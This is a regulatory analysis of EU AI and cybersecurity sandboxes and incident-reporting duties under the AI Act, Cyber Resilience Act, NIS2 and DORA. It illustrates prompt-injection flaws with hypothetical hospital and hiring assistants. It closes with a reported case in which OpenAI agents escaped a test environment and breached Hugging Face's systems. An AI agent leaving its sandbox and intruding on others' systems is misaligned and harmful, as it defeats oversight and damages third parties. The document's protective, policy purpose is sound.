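Such records would be useful to an attacker, since they may describe unrepaired flaws in several companies' products. The draft called for authorities to keep them "in a secure manner" but didn't specify a standard. More organisations may handle the information if the tests take place elsewhere. The final recitals encourage authorities to offer or recommend testing facilities, and to work with existing EU programmes such as the AI Factories, which provide computing power. The plan should list everyone at these facilities who will receive security results.

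A developer in an AI Act regulatory sandbox must still comply with EU laws that the sandbox project does not cover. It must still file any report that NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act requires, even if the competent authority already knows everything in the report.

In the triage example, the testers used fictional records, so the data protection authority could conclude that the test involved no personal data and was outside its remit. The CSIRT may have no supervisory remit at all. The developer and an AI regulator might then be the only participants who know of a flaw that could expose every patient's records after release. The rules would have required the data protection authority to take part if the testers had used real records, even though the flaw would have been the same.

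### A vulnerability that has harmed nobody

The draft required a record of serious incidents but had no heading for vulnerabilities. Under the Act, a serious incident is broadly an event or malfunction that has led to serious harm. The triage flaw does not meet that definition, because the testers found it before anyone exploited it.

Other provisions still apply to a vulnerability that has not harmed anyone. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 57(11) requires adequate mitigation, whether or not the harm has happened. The exit report must also describe the activities carried out and "the related results and learning outcomes" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). A vulnerability found in a security test is one of those results, so an authority that left out an important flaw merely because no patient had been harmed would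 not be reporting the results properly.

So the better reading is that an important vulnerability belongs in the exit report. But the rules do not specify how much the authority must write about it. "Security tests completed and weaknesses corrected" might be enough, although a CSIRT would learn nothing from it about the attack route, the underlying model, or other products at risk. The rules also set no deadline for telling anyone outside the project about a vulnerability.

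### Suspension

The competent authority can suspend the tests, or the company's participation, if no effective mitigation is possible. It would have good grounds to do so if the triage assistant kept revealing other people's records during a live test and the developer could not stop it. The developer can avoid this by restricting the assistant to one patient's record.

The draft extended "no mitigation" to cases where the company had broken the plan or gave reasons for wanting to stop, so the authority could suspend a project on those grounds too. The authority had to inform the AI Office without undue delay and explain its decision. The AI Office needs to read that explanation because a suspension does not necessarily mean the product is dangerous.

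These reasons may contain the best early evidence of a problem that affects several countries. If two national authorities suspended products built on the same model within a week, the AI Office would be well placed to notice the connection. The draft did not require the Office to alert other competent authorities or a CSIRT. Stopping the tests also does not protect a hospital that uses another product with the same weakness.

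### Written proof and exit report

A company that completes its project can ask for written proof of the activities it carried out successfully. Under the draft, this proof would list the activities, the legal requirements examined and whether the company had finished the project. The authority also writes an exit report. The draft expanded this report to include the main regulatory questions and how the parties resolved them, useful tools and practices, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases.

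Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents into account favourably, so that the developer's checks go somewhat faster. Neither document is an approval to sell the product, and the developer still has to demonstrate that it complies. The developer therefore has a reason to want a clean exit report, because one full of security problems could prompt awkward questions from these organisations.

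A detailed account may still serve the developer better. The triage developer could show how often the attack worked before and after the filter was added, and that the attack could no longer reach other patients' records once access was restricted. An assessor could learn much more from this than from a statement that the product had passed its security tests. The account would also help the next developer of a hospital assistant, if the parties agreed to publish it.

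The exit report can be published only if the company and the competent authority both explicitly agree, according to the text of Article 57 that Prighter reproduces. The Commission and the AI Board also need the company's agreement to read the report. The draft instead required the authority to publish without undue delay once the participant agreed. Here too the Act prevails, so an authority can refuse to publish a report that would help attackers, even if the company wants it published.

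The draft let the authority publish key findings without the company's agreement, provided they contained no confidential information. The presumption in favour of disclosure could cause trouble here. The authority can safely publish a useful lesson such as "Hospital assistants should open only the current patient's record" once the developer has made the change, but it should leave out the exact wording of a hidden instruction that still works on other products.

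Testing tools raise a similar problem. The draft required authorities to publish tools developed in a sandbox if they had proved relevant to compliance, unless publication would infringe intellectual property rights. A collection of prompt injection tests could qualify. Other developers could use it to check their products, but so could attackers looking for products that fail. The draft made no explicit exception for security, so the developer had to rely on the Act's general confidentiality rules.

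Even a thorough exit report comes too late to serve as a warning. The draft gave the authority up to two months after the company finished to issue it. If the triage project ended on 31 March 2027, the report could arrive as late as 31 May, 209 days after the testers found the flaw. Exit reports are better suited to lessons about design, and a CSIRT needs a separate message when a flaw is found.

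Publishing in a language that many companies in other countries can read could at least help them learn those lessons. In the final recitals, the Commission asks authorities to do this if possible. A Finnish hospital supplier, for example, is more likely to benefit from a Spanish project if it does not have to translate the report first.

### Requests after the product goes on sale

A market surveillance authority may later investigate a product that went through a regulatory sandbox. Under the draft, the competent authority had to provide information beyond the written proof and exit report if the market surveillance authority requested it. Only sensitive operational data from law enforcement, border control, immigration and asylum authorities was exempt.

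A developer should therefore assume that a vulnerability left out of the exit report can still reach an enforcement authority through the underlying records. The developer cannot veto the request. The Act protects participants from some fines, but only if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

The draft gave CSIRTs no comparable right to request information. Suppose that, a year after the triage project, criminals use hidden text to steal records from a competing product. The market surveillance authority could request the competent authority's file on the triage assistant while investigating that assistant. The CSIRT trying to stop the thefts might not know the file exists. If it did, it would have to rely on the confidentiality rules allowing the competent authority to share the file, or go directly to the developer.

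### General-purpose models and the AI Office's sandbox

A general-purpose model is a trained component that many products can use. An AI system adds the interface, data connections and other software that turn the model into a product. FARI's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025) explains that the Act's definition of an AI regulatory sandbox concerns systems. Articles 57 and 58 and the draft's admission rules also refer to systems, so a developer cannot simply enter an unreleased model on its own.

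A company that has trained a model able to find software flaws can enter the sandbox with a product that contains it, such as a coding assistant. Tests of the assistant would reveal something about the model, but the sandbox plan would concern the assistant and its compliance with the Act. A cybersecurity agency might therefore learn how well the assistant resists malicious instructions without learning what the model could do with other tools and no filters, which is what attackers would want to know.

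National authorities would not normally supervise that coding assistant. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone has supervised most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies with high-risk systems in either category report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national market surveillance authority.

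National authorities still supervise several kinds of system built on a company's own model, including products under EU product safety laws, such as medical devices, and high-risk systems for critical infrastructure. The triage assistant stays at national level because its developer uses another company's model. If the flaw comes from the model, the national authority can require the developer to limit the damage, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on the model itself. The model supplier may therefore have to deal with a different authority from the one that knows about the flaw.

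The amended Article 57 allows but does not require the AI Office to open its own regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises. Small and medium-sized companies would have priority. The Commission originally proposed that the sandbox operate from 2028, according to the law firm CMS, but the adopted article gives no date.

If it does, it must work closely with the relevant competent authorities, especially where a project also examines compliance with other EU laws. Such a project could involve the authorities responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither ENISA nor the CSIRTs are guaranteed a place, although findings about widely used assistants may concern every Member State. The AI Office would also be helping companies over which it has enforcement powers, so those companies will want to know which of its staff can read the test results.

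### The Council's recommendation on other regulatory sandboxes

On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that Member States had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the recommendation on 9 September alongside a European Innovation Act. The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026) sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below and build a shared culture of innovation.

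The proposal was for fields where EU law does not yet provide for regulatory sandboxes, according to Europalov, so it does not change the procedure under the AI Act. It is more relevant to a government that has to write new rules for a programme covering some other technology. The recommendation suggests these rules could cover liability, intellectual property, confidential information and how a company leaves the programme to sell its product. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. Programmes may offer temporary exemptions from legal requirements.

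Countries that run a joint sandbox under the AI Act need to agree how their authorities will divide responsibilities, and the Commission suggests a memorandum of understanding for this. If a Portuguese company tested the triage assistant in a Spanish hospital under a joint programme, the memorandum could state which country's CSIRT receives a vulnerability report and who warns hospitals in the other country.

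## Sandboxes under the Cyber Resilience Act and combined AI and cybersecurity testing

Cybersecurity agencies have no guaranteed place in an AI Act sandbox, but another EU law, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), provides for regulatory sandboxes devoted to security. The Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. It covers toys, door locks, operating systems and phone apps, with or without AI. Manufacturers must design these products securely and keep fixing vulnerabilities after sale. Some reporting duties already apply, but most of the Act takes effect on 11 December 2027.

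Whether the Act covers an AI developer depends partly on how it sells its product. The Act generally doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website. If the developer sells the same assistant as an app, the Act covers the app and any of the developer's own servers that the app needs to work. It probably doesn't cover a model that another company runs on its own servers, because it excludes cloud services that the manufacturer isn't responsible for designing. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, so it would probably not cover the hospital triage assistant.

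Suppose instead that a company sells a program that employers install on their computers to rank job applications. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the program as a software product, and the AI Act classes it as high-risk because it is a recruitment tool. Applicants can exploit a familiar weakness in the program by hiding instructions in their CVs.

### What Article 33 allows

The Commission's original proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act did not mention regulatory sandboxes. Bagni (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes as a Bridge Between AI and Cybersecurity*, traces their inclusion to the European Parliament, where a committee called in 2023 for the Commission, ENISA and the Member States to set them up. The adopted Act covers them in a single paragraph of Article 33, which is mainly about helping small companies. Member States "may, where appropriate" establish cyber resilience regulatory sandboxes,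 and the Commission and ENISA may provide technical support, advice and tools.

| | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must a country have one? | Yes, by 2 August 2027, alone or with others | No |
| Who is in charge? | Competent authority | Market surveillance authority |
| What may enter? | Innovative AI systems | Innovative hardware and software before sale, with or without AI |
| Sandbox plan | Required | Not mentioned |
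| Tests in real-world conditions | Allowed, with safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Documents at the end | Exit report, and written proof on request | None required |
| Protection from fines | Yes, for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith | None in Article 33 |

Bagni expects the lack of a final document to discourage companies from taking part, because they would have nothing to show an assessor later. A company with a flaw to disclose may care more about the lack of protection from fines. Article 33 places the programme under the direct supervision of the market surveillance authority and leaves that authority's corrective powers intact, so the company would be disclosing the flaw to the body that enforces the law.

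Developers don't need a regulatory sandbox just to have users try an early version of their software. Article 4 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets them release unfinished software that does not yet comply, provided that it carries a visible warning and is available only for as long as the tests require. Safety components of certain regulated products are excluded. The main attraction of a sandbox is therefore the authority's advice.

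No Member State is known to have opened a cyber resilience regulatory sandbox as of early December 2026. In April, Ciarravano and Seferi still wrote about them in the future tense. A government that opens one must inform the Commission and the other market surveillance authorities, but Article 33 does not require a public announcement, so a small programme could have gone unnoticed.

Tuscany has come closest to a combined AI and cybersecurity sandbox. Baldini (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes For AI And Cybersecurity*, describes it as the first Italian region to approve a local sandbox covering both subjects, in a regional law of December 2024. The law provides a legal basis, but Regione Toscana's June 2025 presentation, *Approccio alla AI in Toscana*, still treated the sandbox as a plan to develop with national bodies.

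ENISA's *EUCC-CRA call for interest to participate to pilot evaluations* (2025) invited manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies to test how an existing EU security certification scheme fits with the Cyber Resilience Act. These pilots could make compliance easier, but they do not replace supervised development of a new product.

### One product, two laws

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that falls under both laws counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies three conditions:

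- The product meets the security requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I, which concern its design and features.
- The manufacturer's processes meet Part II, which concerns the handling of vulnerabilities.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Summaries tend to omit the third condition. Ciarravano and Seferi, for example, treat meeting the requirements in Annex I as sufficient. But Article 15 also covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, and the developer must show that the product is adequately protected against them. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness, so good security will not make the hiring program compliant if it ranks people badly or fails on an unusual page layout.

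The developer normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both sets of requirements. But for certain security-sensitive products, such as firewalls, the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessment or a certificate. If the AI Act would allow self-assessment for such a product, the developer follows the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for the cybersecurity requirements. The hiring program is not one of these products, and the AI Act allows self-assessment for recruitment systems. A regulatory sandbox might therefore be the only time before sale that an outsider checks whether the program resists hidden instructions.

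The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not amend the Cyber Resilience Act, so it left these three conditions in place. It did add a provision that aligns the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act. This provision has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. Developers should read it alongside Article 12 before relying on the 2024 conditions.

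The Omnibus may also reduce what Article 15 requires of AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new Article 2(13), which permits limits on specific AI Act requirements where one of those laws protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. These limits won't apply to the hiring program, which is high-risk because of what employers use it for.

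The timetable leaves little time for testing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the high-risk rules apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. A country that opens its AI sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, will have four months before the high-risk rules apply to these systems. If the authority took three months to decide on an application, as the Commission's draft rules allowed, even the first applicant would have only a month for testing.

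### The case for joint testing

Bagni, a researcher who also works as a legal officer at the Commission but writes in a personal capacity, wants authorities to test compliance with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act together. He points out that every country must have access to an AI sandbox, whereas cyber resilience sandboxes are optional and subject to few rules. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act expressly lets manufacturers of high-risk AI products enter the AI sandbox, and sandboxes under the AI Act are meant to help develop tools for testing cybersecurity. He therefore sees the AI sandbox as the obvious place to test compliance with both laws.

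*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) proposes dividing the work among authorities. The AI authority would handle risk classification and transparency, the cybersecurity authority would guide the search for vulnerabilities, and the data protection authority would check the use of personal data. The authorities would choose a leader for each project, and the sandbox plan and final documents would cover both laws. The developer would then have less reason to fear that one authority will reject a design another has approved. The paper's example is an AI medical device, a product the Cyber Resilience Act excludes, but the argument applies to the hiring program.

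Joint testing could also widen the developer's protection from fines. The AI Act extends this protection to fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on complying with that law.

Bagni points out that the market surveillance authority under the AI Act also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act for high-risk AI products, which he takes as a sign of how closely the laws are connected. But a separate cybersecurity agency may therefore have no supervisory role for products that fall under both laws, and so no right to join the sandbox under Article 57(10). The AI authority could test against both laws by itself, even if it had no staff who could test a system's security by attacking it.

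A government can remove this obstacle by giving the cybersecurity agency a formal role. Bagni cites a 2024 Italian bill that proposed the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, as an AI authority. The law Italy adopted in September 2025 makes ACN and the digital agency AgID jointly responsible for setting up and running AI sandboxes. However, ACN can also inspect and penalise companies, so the conflict between helping companies and enforcing the rules remains.

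The other difficulties are practical. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may lack staff, expertise and equipment, and a joint sandbox needs all of these from several bodies at once. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), based on a workshop in May and written contributions, recommends giving each participant a single contact point, backed by a network of authorities with named contacts, secure ways to share documents and regular meetings, perhaps monthly. Each authority would take part only as far as the project required. The paper suggests including the authorities for market surveillance, data protection, particular industries and fundamental rights, but does not list CSIRTs.

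Much of this advice comes from the same small group, since Longo, Bagni and Seferi also helped organise the workshop. Bagni's doctoral thesis, *Innovating Regulation to Govern Innovation* (2026), has a broader basis, using interviews with regulators, sandbox operators and participating companies to propose a model in which AI and cybersecurity authorities work together. But the full text is under embargo until 31 March 2027, about four months before the national sandboxes are due.

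### The security of a joint sandbox

Every authority that joins a sandbox can improve the tests, but it can also leak the results. In Ciarravano and Seferi's terms, the search for weaknesses in the hiring program is cybersecurity *through* the sandbox, while cybersecurity *of* the sandbox includes protecting the CVs that defeated the program.

They divide the protection of a sandbox into five parts. Even a programme that only gives advice needs to protect its data, prepare for incidents and control who has access. If it provides computers for testing, it must secure those too. Tests in real-world conditions also require protecting people and premises. Ciarravano and Seferi note that there is no established way to check whether an authority has the resources and procedures to protect what companies give it. A developer could reasonably ask the authority to describe these in writing before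 handing over a working attack. The plan could also give each authority only the information it needs. For example, the data protection authority needs to know that the program can reveal other people's applications, but it usually doesn't need the exact wording that triggers the leak.

They also warn that tests through a sandbox are usually targeted, because the developer and the authority agree in advance what to examine. A program that passes may still have serious flaws in the parts nobody tested.

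### The 3PS model

Seferi's *A working experimentation model for cyber resilience regulatory sandboxes* concludes that a security test should cover products, systems, processes and services. He based this on the risk management measures that 43 regulatory sandboxes and similar schemes around the world asked for, often as a condition of entry. Bahrain's central bank, for example, asked for cybersecurity measures and disaster recovery plans, while India's asked for safeguards for the applicant's IT systems as well as the new product.

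Each component can have a procedural function, which supports ordinary business, or a security function, which other things rely on for protection. The name comes from the initials of the four components and two functions, which give three Ps and three Ss. In banking, a mobile app is a procedural product and fraud detection software is a security product. Seferi would demand stronger evidence for the fraud detection software, because its failure exposes everything that relies on it.

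He then sorted the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements by component. The last column below applies them to the hiring program.

| Component | Requirements include | Question for the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Secure design, safe default settings, protection of data | Can hidden text in a CV make it reveal other applications? |
| System | Access control, limits on harm to connected networks, a list of software components | Which of the employer's databases can it open? |
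| Process | Risk assessment, regular tests, repair of vulnerabilities, a coordinated disclosure policy | Who acts on a researcher's report, and how fast? |
| Service | Security updates, advice to users, details of repaired flaws | How do employers get a repair and learn that they need it? |

The model is a sensible checklist, and countries that used it could compare their results more easily. The evidence for it is weaker than a sample of 43 schemes suggests. Of these, 31 were in financial services and none was a cyber resilience sandbox. Seferi studied what the schemes required of applicants, so his findings don't show whether the measures prevented any harm. He presents the model as a starting point and says researchers still need to try it in working programmes.

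### What a cybersecurity agency would learn

In an AI-only sandbox, testers would probably give the hiring program CVs containing hidden instructions and count how often it obeyed. A security specialist would also ask how the program opens the files. If it uses a free component for reading PDFs, a flaw in that component might let a malicious CV take control of the employer's computer. Because the flaw is outside the AI model, a test of the model could easily miss it. It may still be the more urgent discovery for a CSIRT, because hundreds of unrelated products could contain the same component.

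The agency could get the faulty component's name from the list of software components that the Cyber Resilience Act requires. It could then alert the volunteers who maintain the component and look for other products at risk. But the list need only include top-level components, so faulty code inside one of them might not appear.

The agency would also see how weaknesses combine. A hidden instruction and a program with unnecessary access to the employer's payroll might each do little harm alone, but together they could let a job applicant read everyone's salary. An AI regulator may notice the first weakness and the employer's IT department the second, but a joint test is more likely to find that the two can be combined.

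A joint test would also show the agency whether the developer responds to a vulnerability report, how long the repair takes and whether customers install it. The agency will need to know this if criminals attack the program after release. It could also test whether techniques it has seen in confidential investigations work on a kind of product it rarely gets to examine before sale.

The agency needs permission to use what it has learned to warn anyone else. Article 33 does not require the market surveillance authority to send findings to a CSIRT, and an agency that attends as an adviser may have to keep them confidential. The parties should agree in the sandbox plan when the agency's staff may tell the CSIRT about a flaw and how much they may reveal about the affected product.

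## Reporting duties and voluntary channels in EU law, tested on the AI incidents of 2026

A sandbox plan can set out when an agency's staff may pass on a finding, but a developer or its customer may have a legal duty to report regardless of the plan. Four EU laws impose such duties: NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and, for financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

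### NIS2

NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals, power companies and cloud providers. AI development is not a listed sector, but the directive applies to software that customers use as an online service, as the European Union confirmed in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet may therefore fall under NIS2 as a cloud provider.

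Under Article 23, an organisation must report an incident that has a significant impact on its services. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must send an early warning to its CSIRT or national NIS2 authority within 24 hours of learning of the incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report on the cause and the remedy within a month of that notification.

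Suppose criminals use hidden text to steal patients' records through a hospital's AI assistant. The hospital must report the theft because its service is affected. The developer must report it under NIS2 only if the directive covers the developer and the theft had a significant impact on the developer's service.

In 2024, the Commission set more precise reporting thresholds for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. They include a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and the theft of trade secrets. An AI developer covered by these rules would probably have to report the theft of a model's weights as a theft of trade secrets, even if its service never stopped.

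NIS2 does not require anyone to report a vulnerability merely because it exists, but Article 12 provides a voluntary route. Each Member State names one CSIRT as coordinator, and anyone who finds a flaw can report it there, anonymously if they wish. The coordinator then acts as the go-between in coordinated disclosure. The triage assistant's developer could use this route to report the assistant's flaw, and so could a developer whose model has found hundreds of flaws in other companies' software.

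The same article required ENISA to set up a European vulnerability database, which the agency opened in May 2025. It lists affected products, the severity of each flaw and any available patches. The database covers publicly known vulnerabilities, so a flaw that stays confidential within a sandbox project will not appear there either.

Article 29 also lets organisations covered by NIS2, and others where relevant, set up arrangements to share information directly with each other about threats, vulnerabilities, indicators of compromise and near misses (events that could have caused an incident but didn't). Suppliers can take part, so a group of hospitals could admit the company that makes their AI assistant. The hospitals must tell their national authority when they join or leave the arrangement, but they don't have to report what they share in it.

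Article 30 of NIS2 allows voluntary reports to a CSIRT or authority, including reports of significant incidents, threats and near misses from organisations outside the directive's scope. The CSIRT may deal with mandatory reports first, so voluntary reports could wait a long time during a wave of attacks. A voluntary report does not create additional obligations for the sender.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

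Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event, including for products they sold before that date. They file each report through a single platform run by ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to a coordinating CSIRT, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. That CSIRT then alerts its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but it may delay doing so for cybersecurity reasons.

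The first kind of event is an actively exploited vulnerability, which means the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. If testers discover that a CV with hidden instructions makes the hiring program reveal other people's applications, the developer does not have to report it. If a job applicant then uses such a CV to read a rival's application, the developer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

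The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security. An attacker who broke into the developer's servers and added malicious code to the next update would cause one, even if the original program had no flaw. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. In both cases the manufacturer must also inform affected users.

Article 15 lets manufacturers and others voluntarily report further vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses. An AI developer that finds a flaw in somebody else's product can therefore tell a CSIRT or ENISA, but that product's manufacturer must still report active exploitation.

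### DORA

DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 45 lets them exchange threat information within trusted communities if they protect confidential business information and personal data and respect competition law. Their sharing agreement can give public authorities and technology suppliers a role. A group of banks could therefore include an AI developer whose model they all use, but the developer has no right to join.

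Financial firms must also report major technology incidents to their supervisor. The first notice is due within four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. No other deadline in these four laws is as short. A developer that supplies a bank should expect the contract to require information even faster, since the bank can't describe a failure in the developer's model without the developer's help.

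### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's reporting duties depend on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
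- serious harm to property or the environment.

These results are the core of the Commission's draft guidance on the definition, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The word "indirectly" widens the definition. In an example from the draft, cited by the law firm Latham & Watkins, an AI system produces a wrong medical analysis, a clinician relies on it, and the patient is harmed. The clinician's decision does not break the causal link.

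Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. Providers have at most 15 days to report, or 10 if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's device rules have their own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

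Companies will have little to report under Article 73 for another year. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026) and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

A separate duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act classes these as models with systemic risk because their abilities could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office without undue delay and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

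"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The periods run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights;
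- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

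The five-day category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. An AI agent could break into a company's servers, read confidential files and leave without causing any of the four results the definition lists. A signatory would have good reason to report this under the Code, while a company that had not signed could argue that no serious incident had happened.

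### Triggers, recipients and deadlines

The table lists the duties and voluntary channels under the rules in force in December 2026. The last column is about an AI product that its developer has not yet sold or released.

| Rule | Who reports what | Recipient | Deadline | Available or required before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Covered organisations: incidents with a significant impact on their services | CSIRT or NIS2 authority | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification | Yes, if a covered organisation's services are affected |
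| NIS2, Article 12 | Anyone: vulnerabilities | Coordinating CSIRT | Voluntary | Yes |
| NIS2, Article 29 | Covered organisations and relevant others: threats, vulnerabilities, near misses | One another | Voluntary | Yes |
| NIS2, Article 30 | Covered organisations: incidents, threats, near misses. Others: the same, but only significant incidents | CSIRT or NIS2 authority | Voluntary | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers: actively exploited vulnerabilities | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or workaround | No |
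| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers: severe incidents | Coordinating CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour notification | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 15 | Anyone: vulnerabilities, threats, incidents, near misses | Coordinating CSIRT or ENISA | Voluntary | Unclear |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms: major technology incidents | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness; update 72 hours later; final report a month after the update | Yes, if a financial firm's systems are affected |
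| DORA, Article 45 | Financial firms: threat information | One another | Voluntary | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | Market surveillance authority | 15, 10 or 2 days | No, but see the rule on real-world tests below |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk: serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | Disputed |
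| Code of Practice | Signatories: serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Disputed |

A hospital that loses patients' records may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation. It would then report the same theft to two authorities on two forms, while its software supplier would report it to a third authority.

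In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point to reduce this duplication. An organisation would submit its information once, through a system run by ENISA that would send it to each authority entitled to it. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, DORA, the data protection rules and two other EU laws, but not serious incidents under the AI Act. It is part of a separate Digital Omnibus from the one on AI that became law in July 2026. It has not yet been adopted, so companies must keep using the existing channels.

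### What a sandbox project must report

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 73 apply to products on the market. A developer that is still testing the hiring program in a regulatory sandbox and has not supplied it to anyone therefore has no Article 14 duty to report a flaw in it.

The position changes if the project affects an organisation that already has reporting duties. If a hospital connects the triage assistant to its network for a real-world test and an attacker uses the assistant to disrupt admissions, the hospital must report the incident under NIS2, even though the assistant is not yet on sale. The developer has to give the hospital enough information to report within 24 hours, so the sandbox plan should name a contact who can answer at night and at weekends.

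Under Article 60 of the AI Act, a company that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox must report any serious incident during the test to the market surveillance authority. Inside a sandbox, the duty depends more on the sandbox plan and the competent authority's supervision, so a developer there could have a less explicit reporting duty than one testing outside. The plan can correct this by adopting the Article 73 deadlines.

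### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed the agent's activity from more than 17,000 records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

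On 21 July, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. They had left a test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

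The public learned of the attack five days before it learned whose agents were behind it. For the victim, knowing whose agents were responsible was at least as useful as knowing about the attack. A company that believes criminals have broken in has to consider extortion and the sale of its data, and may spend days looking for criminals who don't exist. OpenAI could also provide records of the agents' actions that no outside investigator had.

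Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, but does not say when. OpenAI probably reported it under Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. The company knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were involved, so the initial report was due by 26 July, or earlier if it had made the connection before its announcement. By 1 August, the Commission was discussing the summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). That suggests a fairly prompt exchange but does not establish that OpenAI met the deadline.

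The other laws fit the case less well. Under NIS2, the main question is whether Hugging Face had to report. It might count as a cloud provider, since it hosts other companies' models and data. It would then have had to send an early warning within 24 hours if the impact was significant. NIS2 reports are usually confidential, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that none was filed. OpenAI would have had to report under NIS2 only if the incident significantly affected its own services.

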